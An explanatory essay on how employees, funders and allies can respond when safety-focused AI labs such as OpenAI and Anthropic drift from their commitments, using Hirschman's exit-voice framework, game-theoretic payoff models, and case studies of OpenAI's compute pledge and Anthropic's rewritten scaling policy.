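# Exit or voice: what employees, funders and allies can do when a safety-motivated AI lab drifts

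## What counts as drift, and what can supporters do about it?

A safety-motivated AI lab is a company that people founded or supported largely because they expected it to make advanced artificial intelligence safer. The main examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both attracted researchers, money and goodwill by promising unusual care with a technology their own leaders think could be catastrophic. Some of their supporters have since concluded that one of the companies has departed from its promises. These supporters can stay and argue, criticize the company in public, or withdraw their help.

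### Supporters and their options

Employees give a lab labor and expertise in frontier AI that few people have. Funders give money, either as donors or as investors who care about the mission as well as the return. Allies are supporters who neither work for the lab nor fund it, such as evaluators who test its models, academics, nonprofits, and career advisers who send it recruits. They give cooperation or endorsement, whose value is easy to overlook. For example, Anthropic modeled its main safety policy on a framework from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and credited METR in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Readers who respect METR may trust the policy more because of that credit.

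The usual terms for the choice supporters face come from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which examines how customers, members and citizens respond when an organization gets worse. Exit means leaving, which for a lab's supporters means withdrawing labor, money or cooperation. Voice means trying to change the organization through complaint, argument or pressure, in private or in public. Loyalty is attachment that delays exit. Hirschman expected loyal members to speak up, but later scholars pointed out that loyalty can also keep people quiet, especially at work, where a manager may see a complaint as disloyal.

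Exit and voice combine in several ways, and OpenAI's staff tried most of them in the months around May 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led a team studying how to control future AI systems, resigned and then criticized the company in public. Other people who knew the team's work used voice without exit by speaking anonymously to the journalist Jeremy Kahn, some because they feared for their jobs. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) also described departure papers under which people who criticized OpenAI after leaving could lose vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Such terms push people to leave silently. Leike's co-leader, the OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, is harder to classify. As a director he voted to fire the chief executive in November 2023, then publicly expressed regret and never returned to work, but he did not formally leave for another six months.

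### Two labs built on a promise

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, with the stated aim that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity. In 2019 it added a profit-making arm, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise capital. The company reworked this arrangement in 2025. The board made serious use of its power once, when it fired Altman in November 2023. Staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever and several other directors who had backed the dismissal left the board.

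Anthropic itself began with an exit from OpenAI, when a group of employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left after disagreements over the company's direction. They founded the new lab in 2021, arguing that a developer at the frontier could do safety research on the most capable models and set an example for competitors. They also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with power to appoint directors. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the training and release of stronger models to stronger safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

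### Telling drift from a change of policy

Drift is a lasting departure of a lab's conduct from the safety commitments that won it support, while a lapse is smaller. In an October 2024 policy update, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of model tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). Few people would leave a company over a three-day delay, but a lapse can end in a looser rule. In the same update, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

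Four questions help to tell drift from a defensible change of policy. One is whether the lab made a specific commitment. Many people in AI safety once believed that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. The blogger thezvi, who shared that belief, concedes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company may never have strictly promised this, but he holds that it knew people were making career decisions on that understanding and did not correct them. This is a serious complaint about Anthropic's candor, but it is weak evidence of a broken promise because nobody can produce the promise.

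It also matters whether the lab broke its commitment or revised it openly before the time came to honor it, since an open revision gives supporters a chance to object or leave. A lab that changes course because of something it has learned since making the promise has a better excuse than one that cites a difficulty anyone could have foreseen. Finally, it matters whether directors, staff and outsiders can still see and check as much as they could before. A lab may have good reasons for loosening a rule, but if it also makes its conduct harder to inspect, supporters have to trust those reasons without being able to check them.

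### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is the computing power of specialized chips. The announcement was also a recruiting notice, so the pledge was part of what OpenAI offered the researchers it hoped to hire.

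Ten months later, both leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team of about 25 people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn it had never received anything close to 20%. The team drew on the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed each quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. Leike wrote after resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

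Whether this broke the pledge depends on how one reads it. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, a fixed quantity that shrinks as a share of the total whenever the company buys more chips. Spread evenly over four years, it comes to 5% of the 2023 amount each year, or 2.5% of the total once that total has doubled. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned whether to expect an even spread, a full 20% every year, or a little for three years and most of it in the fourth. If most of it was due in the fourth year, OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver.

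OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that safety work had to keep pace with each new model, with more weight on testing models under development than on theories about later ones. In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI said it had always meant the 20% for safety efforts across the company, not for one team, and that it was still keeping the commitment.

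The original text partly supports that defense, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But the pledge was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and the company said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. Counting those efforts toward the 20% replaces the pledge with one that is easier to meet.

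OpenAI committed to a definite number without an agreed way of counting it. It never announced a revision, but it offered a new interpretation after the criticism had begun. It gave no public reason for refusing the team's requests. Nobody outside the company could check the figure, and oversight weakened further when the team lost Sutskever, the one member with enough standing to win arguments over compute. These accounts are strong evidence that OpenAI drifted from the purpose of the pledge, but they don't prove that it broke the literal terms. Kahn's sources also disagreed about the timing of the compute shortage. Five said that it worsened after the board crisis of November 2023, while one said that the team had faced it from the beginning. If that one source is right, "drift" is the wrong word, because OpenAI never began to keep the pledge.

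### Anthropic's rewritten scaling policy

Anthropic's policy used "AI Safety Levels", sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more capable. For example, a model that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make biological weapons required the third level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. As late as May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

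The policy always had an escape clause, and Williams and Freund trace how it broadened. In the 2023 version, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act.

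On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier policy with version 3.0, which dropped the language that implied a pause. The company now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it moved its most demanding requirements, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, to the recommendations. It kept the safeguards already in place and added a published, nonbinding roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July text, retains a conditional form of the pause. The company commits to delaying development of a model that could automate AI research if it lacks a strong safety argument for it, but only while it believes it has a significant lead, or if every competitor near that level can already make such an argument.

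Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite in its announcement. Its tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. In the policy itself, it added that if careful developers paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. Williams and Freund explain that the old rules also discouraged honesty, because Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed when doing so could have forced it to stop.

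Critics answered that people had relied on the pause. thezvi credited Anthropic with announcing the change in advance but still called it a broken promise. He cited Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made "any kind of U-turn." Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that the early text, and what many staff said about it, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and that this deserved criticism. He also agreed that the policy had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety. The dispute therefore fits the definition of drift, which concerns the commitments that won a lab its support.

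Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably. They had doubted Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest revision to a promise the company would not keep.

Anthropic revised its policy openly, but at a time when it may have been close to crossing one of the policy's thresholds. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, the company had concluded that its newest model could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to develop a case explaining how it had reduced the risks of misaligned models to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. Staff had also known about the possible change for much longer than outsiders. Thomas dates early internal discussion of it to January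 2025, four months before Anthropic published version 2.2 with the old commitment intact. Employees therefore had a year to use their voice, an opportunity that most allies and funders presumably lacked.

Some of the reasons are better than others. Anthropic learned that its tests were ambiguous when it ran them, but it had foreseen reckless competitors in 2023 and included an escape clause in the policy for that reason.

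Some oversight of Anthropic has weakened and some has strengthened. The company sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and it must seek outside review of a risk report only in narrow circumstances. But the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve the report if the company justifies going ahead mainly by citing the risks other developers already impose. Since April 2026 the trust can also demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewer. In July the company narrowed access to fully unredacted reports, which must now go to at least 200 staff rather than to everyone with regular clearance.

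The change looks more like an open retreat from a commitment than a breach of one. Anthropic has rewritten its policy but has not lowered its existing safeguards, so its conduct has not yet departed from the old policy. Still, a supporter who joined because of the promised pause has lost their reason for joining.

### Objecting to the race itself

Some supporters would object even if a lab had kept every promise, because they oppose companies racing to build ever more capable AI and safety-minded people helping any of them do it. Habryka, for example, in remarks that thezvi reproduces, calls the old scaling policy unworkable and says Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he wants the company held to account for the broken promise. He also thinks Anthropic should stop building stronger models and campaign for a general pause, but he would not base that demand on the policy. Others in the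 same discussion think racing is the right course for a careful lab in the conditions of 2026.

The four questions don't help in this dispute, because a lab can pass all of them and go on racing. Supporters who allege a broken promise can ask the lab to keep it, restore it, explain it or let outsiders check, and the lab can do any of these alone. If they object to the race instead, they can ask one lab to stop, but Anthropic's answer is that its competitors would carry on. If that is right, the remedy has to bind every developer at once, and supporters need to reach legislators. Anthropic says third-party governance of all frontier developers is probably the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into effect. Williams and Freund reply that by this logic the company should lobby harder for stronger rules, and supporters can demand this without first proving that Anthropic broke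 its word.

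## When does the threat to leave make an organization listen?

A good argument is sometimes enough to persuade a lab to do what its supporters ask. When it isn't, the lab may still agree if it fears losing them. The theory of when a threat to leave works comes from studies of customers, citizens and shareholders, and it only partly applies to AI labs.

### Hirschman's argument

Hirschman started by asking why service on the Nigerian railways stayed poor when economists would expect competition from trucks for freight to force an improvement. He argued that the customers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained loudest, had already switched to trucks. Public money covered the lost revenue, so managers had little to fear from either complaints or bankruptcy.

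Hirschman saw the same pattern in public schools. When a school gets worse, the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people best able to explain what is wrong with it. He concluded that a monopoly can sometimes be better, because it keeps such people inside and complaining. He noted that Latin American governments had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile to weaken opposition at home. At an AI lab, the employees most worried about safety may likewise be the first to leave. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, they could no longer argue from inside it.

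But Hirschman thought voice works better when the people complaining could leave, since an organization can more easily ignore members who will stay whatever happens. He therefore saw a use for loyalty, which gives concerned members time to argue while they can still leave. He thought people with nowhere else to go could sometimes have power too, because they have the most reason to protest.

Hirschman's discussion of organizations that harm the whole of society is directly relevant to AI labs. A customer who stops buying a bad product is rid of it, but a member who leaves such an organization still suffers the harm. Members who believe their departure would make the organization more dangerous have a reason to stay, and that reason grows stronger as the organization gets worse. Hirschman thought people usually argue this way to excuse opportunism. He reluctantly made an exception for organizations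 capable of the most extreme harms, such as powerful states, because it may be vital to have some sensible people inside in a crisis.

### Solving the game

Hirschman never turned these ideas into a formal model. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) presents one in which a government has taken something from a citizen, perhaps by raising a tax. The same game can describe a lab that has withdrawn something its supporters valued, such as computing power for safety research.

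The disputed benefit is worth 1 to each side. E is the value to the supporter of leaving, compared with staying and accepting the change. L is the value to the lab of keeping the supporter, which might come from their work or the trust their name brings. c is what the supporter loses by complaining, in effort or in risk to their career. L and c are positive, while E can be negative. The supporter moves first and can leave, complain or stay silent. The model's term for staying silent is "loyalty", which here means only accepting the change and carrying on, with or without any feeling of attachment. If the supporter complains, the lab can yield or refuse, and after a refusal the supporter either leaves or stays.

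| Outcome | Supporter's payoff | Lab's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter leaves at once | E | 1 |
| Supporter stays silent | 0 | 1 + L |
| Supporter complains and the lab yields | 1 − c | L |
| Supporter complains, the lab refuses, supporter leaves | E − c | 1 |
| Supporter complains, the lab refuses, supporter stays | −c | 1 + L |

We solve the game by working backward from the last decision. A supporter whose complaint has failed compares leaving, which yields E − c, with staying, which yields −c. The loss from complaining, c, is the same either way, so they leave only if E is greater than 0. In that case, they have a credible exit threat.

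The lab can foresee this when it answers the complaint. If the supporter would stay anyway, the lab gets 1 + L by refusing and only L by yielding, so it refuses. If the supporter would leave, the lab gets 1 by refusing and L by yielding, so it yields only if L is greater than 1, meaning that it values the supporter more than the thing it took.

The supporter can foresee this at the start. A complaint will succeed only if E > 0 and L > 1. If either condition fails, the supporter would lose c by complaining and change nothing, so the supporter leaves at once if E > 0 and otherwise stays and says nothing. If both conditions hold, a complaint yields 1 − c, so it is worth making when 1 − c > E.

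Suppose a researcher has a decent offer elsewhere, so that E = 0.3, while L = 1.5 and c = 0.2. If the lab refused, the researcher would leave, because leaving would then be worth 0.1 and staying −0.2. The lab would get 1 if the researcher left but gets 1.5 by yielding, so it yields. The researcher ends up with 0.8, compared with 0.3 for leaving without objecting first.

Now suppose the lab could replace this researcher more easily, so L falls to 0.6. Refusing still brings the lab 1, but yielding brings only 0.6, so the lab would refuse. The researcher can leave but can't change that decision. They therefore leave at once and get 0.3, rather than complaining first and getting 0.1.

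Suppose L is again 1.5 but E = −0.4, perhaps because the researcher would lose valuable shares by leaving. After a refusal, the researcher would get −0.6 by leaving and −0.2 by staying, so they would stay. The lab can therefore refuse and collect 2.5. The researcher knows this and says nothing. The lab needs this researcher just as much as the one with the decent offer, but it has no reason to give them anything.

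A supporter who has leverage may also leave without using it if complaining is too burdensome. If c were 0.8, the researcher with the decent offer would get 0.2 by complaining successfully and 0.3 by leaving, so they would leave even though the lab would have yielded. Clark and colleagues describe the same pattern in wealthy parents who could force a public school to reform but send their children to private schools instead.

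This result partly reverses Hirschman's account, in which people often decide whether to leave by judging whether a complaint would work. In the game, a complaint works only because the person might leave, and only if the organization needs them. The accounts differ partly because Hirschman had in mind an accidental decline that managers would want to correct, so a complaint could help just by informing them. In the game, the organization acted on purpose and already knows what it did. An employee could usefully point out a lapse like Anthropic's late model tests. But Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy deliberately, so supporters who objected needed either a better argument or some leverage.

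The game treats a group of supporters as one person, which assumes they have already agreed to act together. If they haven't, Hirschman's worry about early departures applies again. If ten researchers are each worth 0.15 to the lab, together they are worth 1.5, and the lab will yield if all ten would otherwise leave. But if the four most concerned resign early, the other six are worth only 0.9, and the lab can ignore them.

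The game also leaves out pressure that stops only when the lab yields. In a longer version, Clark and colleagues include the damage that a complaint does to the organization, but the damage is the same whether the organization yields or refuses, so it can't affect the choice. If supporters campaigned until the lab yielded, and holding out reduced the lab's payoff by more than 1, they could win without threatening to leave. Citizens who can't leave a country sometimes force its government to back down this way.

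### What protest and silence reveal

If everyone knew all the values, nobody would protest in public. Clark and colleagues show this by adding an earlier move, in which the organization decides whether to take the benefit. If it doesn't, it keeps a satisfied supporter worth L.

When the researcher has E = 0.3 and L = 1.5, the lab gets 1.5 by leaving the benefit alone. If it took the benefit, the researcher would complain, and the lab would have to give the benefit back and also suffer the damage from the complaint, so it never takes it. If L is only 0.6, the lab takes the benefit, because that gets it 1 instead of 0.6, and the researcher leaves without complaining. A researcher who can't realistically leave also loses the benefit and stays silent. An observer would see no protest in any of these cases.

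The most powerful supporters may therefore be the quietest. Clark and colleagues argue, for example, that the US government rescued banks faster than carmakers in the 2008 financial crisis partly because banks could more credibly move their business elsewhere. Similarly, a lab might drop a plan because a few researchers would quit over it, and outsiders would never learn about it. A record of open letters and resignations leaves out such cases, so it probably makes supporters look weaker than they are.

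Protest suggests that somebody is uncertain or has made a mistake. Supporters may overestimate how much the lab needs them. If so, they complain, the lab refuses, and they leave.

The lab may instead be the uncertain side, because it doesn't know who would really leave. Let p be the probability that a supporter would leave after a refusal. With L = 1.5, yielding brings the lab 1.5, while refusing brings 1 + 1.5(1 − p) on average, so yielding is better only if p is above two-thirds. A lab that believes p is that high will yield even to supporters who are bluffing, so those without a good alternative should avoid revealing that they lack one. A board that receives a mass threat to resign, such as the OpenAI staff letter of November 2023, can't tell how many of the signatories mean it.

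Some people also protest because they think it is right, whatever the result. Hirschman's later essay *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980), which shares its title with his book, considers how the cost of voice can become a benefit. In the game this would make c negative, and even a supporter who could never leave would rather complain than stay silent, but the lab would still refuse. Such protest shows how strongly people feel, but it isn't evidence that they have leverage.

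Silence is just as hard to interpret, because people may be content or may have given up. Before 1989, most observers thought East Germany's communist government was stable and didn't much need its citizens' support. In May of that year Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans their first realistic way out since the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. People who had been quiet for decades began to protest in Leipzig and East Berlin, and the government eventually opened the Wall. Clark and colleagues conclude that the government had depended on its citizens all along, but could ignore them while they had nowhere to go. The case is also evidence that exit doesn't always weaken voice, and Hirschman acknowledged in 1993 that the two had worked together in East Germany.

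A resignation gives clearer evidence about the person who resigns than about the lab. It shows that they preferred leaving to accepting the change. They may have known that the lab would reject their objections, or they may never have raised any because they had a good offer elsewhere or thought complaining was too risky.

It is not always good when an organization gives in. Clark and colleagues point out that the benefit the organization took away may have been an unfair privilege. Employees can use the same leverage to protect the value of their shares as to protect safety research.

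### Votes against boycotts

In the game, one supporter has lost a benefit, but people who worry about AI safety mostly fear a harm to everyone. In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) study a problem closer to that fear, in which companies pollute and some investors, customers and workers object.

In the model, each company can stay dirty and cause harm h, or pay a cost d to become clean. Cleaning up is good for society if h is greater than d. The harm is spread so widely that no individual notices one company's share of it, so a purely selfish person would do nothing. But some people give weight to the welfare of others when they decide. This weight, λ, runs from 0 for a selfish person to 1 for someone who counts a stranger's welfare as fully as their own. Everybody in the model knows h and d, each shareholder owns small pieces of many companies, and shareholders can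 hold a binding vote on whether a company cleans up.

Consider a shareholder who owns a fraction s of one company. Cleaning up costs this person sd. The rest of the world gains h − (1 − s)d, which is the harm avoided minus the cost to the other shareholders. The shareholder votes for the cleanup if

λ[h − (1 − s)d] > sd.

As s shrinks toward zero, so does the personal cost, and the condition becomes h > d for any λ above zero. So if most shareholders are even slightly socially responsible, the vote gives the best result for society. A binding vote also solves the free-rider problem because, like a tax, it makes everybody pay, including those who voted against it.

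Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with a 1984 decision by the chemical company DuPont. It could release a toxic substance into the Ohio River or spend $19 million on incineration and avoid harm worth $350 million. Incineration would have cost an investor with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 about 19 cents, so even very slight concern for others would have been enough to win their vote. The Bronfman family, which owned about a fifth of DuPont, would have lost $3.8 million. They would have preferred pollution unless they weighted other people's welfare at about 1% or more. DuPont chose to pollute, but the researchers stress that the calculation is hypothetical, and they have no evidence that the family took part in the decision.

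Exit is weaker in the model because other people replace those who leave. When responsible investors sell their shares in dirty companies, the price falls, and managers who want a high share price have a reason to clean up. But selfish investors buy the cheaper shares, which limits the fall. If 30% of investors refuse to hold dirty shares, a dirty company loses only 30% of what a cleanup would cost it, and fewer than 30% of companies become clean.

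Refusing dirty shares also means giving up profit, so only people who care a great deal will do it. An investor will never join in if λh is less than three-quarters of d, so the most responsible investors must be willing to pay most of the cost of a cleanup by themselves. If every company faced DuPont's choice, this would require a λ of about 0.04, far more than a vote requires. If nobody cares that much, nobody sells and every company stays dirty. If some people do, a campaign can grow, because each new member makes joining more attractive to others.

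When most shareholders are selfish, exit works better than voice. The majority would vote against any cleanup that cost them money, so a responsible minority would achieve nothing by voting. Selling their shares can still push some companies, though never all, to clean up if the minority cares enough.

Exit can also leave society worse off. Suppose a cleanup costs 10 and prevents harm worth only 9. Shareholders who considered everyone's interests would vote against it. But someone with a λ of 1 may refuse dirty shares if enough others do, because λh is 9, which is more than three-quarters of 10. They compare the pollution they prevent with only their own sacrifice, so they may sell even though the cleanup is a waste of money. Voting can go wrong in a similar way if voters count the harm but ignore what it costs other people to prevent it.

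The evidence that Broccardo and colleagues review is mostly consistent with their model on exit. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan found in 1999 that divestment from South Africa under apartheid had no effect on the share prices of South African companies. Boycotts have done somewhat better. In a 1985 study, Friedman found that 24 of 90 boycotts were at least partly successful, but he didn't establish whether lost sales or bad publicity was the cause. Several studies find that responsible funds have changed companies by talking to managers in private. This supports voice in general, but the model describes voice as a binding vote.

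### How well the models fit AI labs

In Clark and colleagues' game, supporters who leave escape the change they disliked, but nobody can escape an AI catastrophe by resigning. For a supporter who fears one, E has to include whatever the lab does after they leave. If the researcher whose E was 0.3 believes that a less careful replacement would do damage they would count as a loss of 0.7, their E falls to −0.4, and they stay silent, like the researcher who couldn't afford to leave. If the lab knows what they believe, it can ignore them, even though any of its rivals would hire them. People who stay to prevent the worst may be right to, but they give up the threat that would have made the lab listen.

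The pollution model is closer to the case of an AI lab, because the harm in it falls on everyone. Broccardo and colleagues expect a boycott by workers to succeed more often than one by customers if the workers are highly qualified and hard to replace. If one employer dominates the market, a large enough group of objectors can change its conduct without losing anything themselves.

No single lab dominates the market for AI researchers, however. Competition between labs makes leaving easier, which raises E, and it may also raise L, since a lab loses more when a researcher joins a rival than when they retire. But a researcher who moves to a lab with weaker safeguards hurts their old employer without making anybody safer, and the old employer can fill the vacancy with someone who doesn't share the objection. Neither model covers researchers who leave to start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders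 did.

Drift can reduce a supporter's leverage. A lab that has lost interest in safety research has less reason to keep its safety researchers, so their leverage may fall just when they most want to use it. Engineers who build the lab's main products probably have more leverage, but they may care less about the broken promise.

The strong result for voice in the pollution model doesn't apply to most of a lab's supporters, because they have no vote. Broccardo and colleagues deliberately leave out other forms of voice, such as complaints by workers. They also note that founders who expect pressure from shareholders may protect themselves in advance, for example with a class of shares that carries extra votes. The plans for Anthropic's stock-market listing give public shareholders almost no control. Even employees who can vote might not choose safety over profit if much of their wealth is in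 the lab's shares, because they would have a lot to lose, like the Bronfman family and unlike the investor who would have lost 19 cents.

In the model, voters also know how large the harm is and what preventing it would cost. A lab's supporters disagree about both, as their dispute over racing shows, so a well-meaning majority could vote for the wrong policy.

A threat to leave also has to last. Investors who have sold their shares in dirty companies will be tempted to buy them back once some of those companies have cleaned up, and companies that expect this won't clean up. Resignations are easier to see than share sales and harder to reverse, so a lab has more reason to take them seriously. But the lab may also break its side of the bargain. In the game-theoretic model, the game ends when the organization yields, whereas a promise like OpenAI's, to provide computing power over four years,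 leaves the lab plenty of time to change course, and the people who won the concession may have left by then.

Finally, leaving can influence people outside the company. Broccardo and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their analysis is that it treats people's concern for others as fixed. An exit campaign can make news every time a well-known person joins, while the media cover a shareholder vote at most twice. A determined minority may therefore achieve more by leaving than it could by voting, although a campaign can succeed whether or not its goal is good. Influence on outsiders matters most to supporters who object to the AI race as a whole, since they may care more about how a resignation affects voters and legislators than how it affects the employer.

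## Does staying preserve influence or lend credibility to the lab's new course?

Employees who stay at a drifting lab keep their access to its decisions, but their presence may make the lab look more trustworthy than it is. People who worry about AI disagree about which effect is larger, and they argue mostly from testimony and analogy because nobody has measured either.

### What people can do from inside

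*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) makes a case for staying even at a careless company. Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely when nobody can fully trust them. He imagines a rushed company that talks about AI risk without taking it seriously, where ten employees are seriously concerned that AI systems could turn against their makers. The ten have perhaps 3% of the company's computing power and little political capital, and their colleagues will undo any safeguard that slows down their work. Shlegeris thinks they could still reduce the risk substantially by collecting evidence of danger and installing safeguards that require few resources, while the many sympathizers outside the company developed methods for them to use.

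People who do this work at Google DeepMind give a similar account. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team there, told Robert Wiblin in 2025 that he once assumed a large company would already have done anything worth doing. He now thinks this is badly wrong, because hardly anyone has the job of looking for gaps, and busy managers will often accept a safeguard if the safety team has already written the code. Rohin Shah, who heads the company's work on advanced AI safety, told Wiblin that a model like Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints, and that a change meant to improve safety can interfere with any of the others, so the company makes only a few safety changes at a time. Shah's team has plenty of ideas and needs people who can get the obvious ones into the product. He credits Redwood's outside research with shaping his plans for monitoring AI systems, but someone inside the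 company still had to adopt it.

Insiders also know things that outsiders can only suspect. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Two colleagues who stayed at the company supported some of his claims publicly (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superhuman AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried.

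Nanda and Shah have a reason to believe that their work matters, and neither counts the safeguards that would not exist without it. People who have left other labs describe less influence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company was increasingly marginalizing people who focused on the safety of advanced AI. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote that it had become difficult to make sure the organization's principles guided its actions, according to 10News. People who leave also have reasons to believe that staying was pointless, so their testimony isn't neutral either.

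### Should fewer safety staff quit?

In the comments on Shlegeris's post, the blogger Scott Alexander asked whether the argument implied that fewer safety people should quit leading labs in protest. Shlegeris answered that most of the people he had talked to who left weren't really protesting, but had found their workplace very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. He usually advises people in that position to stay if their company has very few safety staff, although it depends on their skills. He made an exception for Anthropic, because so many employees there would try to install reasonable safeguards that one more adds much less.

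Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, thought that only one or two people had quit a leading lab to protest its safety policies, and that none of them had seen staying as a viable option. He also thought Shlegeris greatly overestimated the influence and resources that safety staff would have at a careless company. Another participant counted about six people who had criticized OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left, whatever their reasons for leaving.

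Shah sided with Hatfield-Dodds on influence. He argued that almost every useful safeguard disrupts someone else's work, and he expected the ten to get about 0.3% of the company's computing power. He thought ten safety researchers picked at random would probably accomplish little, though a well-chosen group might do something. But he conceded that the ten could probably monitor the company's internal use of its models after the fact, and he thought people could do useful safety work even with 0.3%.

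If Shlegeris and Nanda are both right, an additional safety researcher matters most at companies with few others, but can also get the least done there. Nanda told Wiblin that only certain people should try working at these companies. He said they need to be able to navigate an organization, create opportunities for themselves, get along with colleagues they disagree with on important questions, and think independently. Many employees who could use Shlegeris's argument to justify staying don't fit that description.

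### Helping the lab recruit

Safety staff may attract people who then make the lab's models more powerful. Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The State of AI reports that he chose Anthropic for its safety reputation. His case shows how this can happen, though he was presumably also judging the company's policies and leaders, not only its safety staff.

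An experiment gives this idea some independent support. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Vanessa Burbano (2016) offered jobs in online labor markets and found that workers who were told about the employer's socially responsible conduct asked for less pay than those who weren't. But the jobs were short, so the workers had much less at stake than a researcher choosing a career. They also read about the employer's conduct in a message from the employer, whereas AI researchers can ask friends who work at the lab.

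The credibility that safety researchers lend a lab by staying would matter less for recruitment if engineers came for the pay and the chance to work on the best models. Both are attractive, and Fortune (2026) puts Anthropic's base salaries above $400,000. OpenAI has stayed at the frontier since it lost its best-known safety researchers in 2024, so a lab can evidently recruit without them. But OpenAI may have had to pay more, and outsiders can't see who turned it down.

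Joe Carlsmith gives the fullest reply to this worry. He is a philosopher who left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he concedes that the company may already employ too many of the people who work on AI safety, which could encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticize Anthropic, and deprive nonprofits, governments and other labs of staff. He joined anyway because he thought he could do this particular work better there, and he sees some benefit in having many colleagues who share his concerns.

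That reply covers recruits who work on safety. For engineers who join because of the lab's reputation and then speed up the AI race, Carlsmith has to rely on his broader judgment that Anthropic does more good than harm, and he admits he is less sure of this than he would like.

### Reassuring the public and regulators

Outsiders may also conclude that a lab must be reasonably safe if people who fear AI are willing to work there. In *Safety researchers should take public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau (2025) argue that safety-minded employees make AI companies look more responsible, so governments see less need to coordinate a halt. They want employees who would prefer an international ban on dangerously capable AI to say so in public, even if they keep their jobs.

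Nate Soares, who co-wrote a 2025 book calling for such a ban, supported them in the comments. He said policymakers can't tell whether the danger is real, partly because people at the labs never say that the world would be better off without the race. Nanda doubted that more statements would help. Officials can already hear warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, and Nanda would be shocked if more than 50 of the labs' thousands of employees joined in. Many safety staff, including Nanda, don't think campaigning for a ban is the best plan. But he conceded that he avoids some subjects in interviews, which may mislead listeners who assume he is saying everything he thinks. He considered this a real drawback, but an acceptable one.

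His concession is good evidence that employees can mislead the public without intending to. It is much less clear whether this has ever weakened a law or delayed an investigation. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in reassuring people. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned in its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business.

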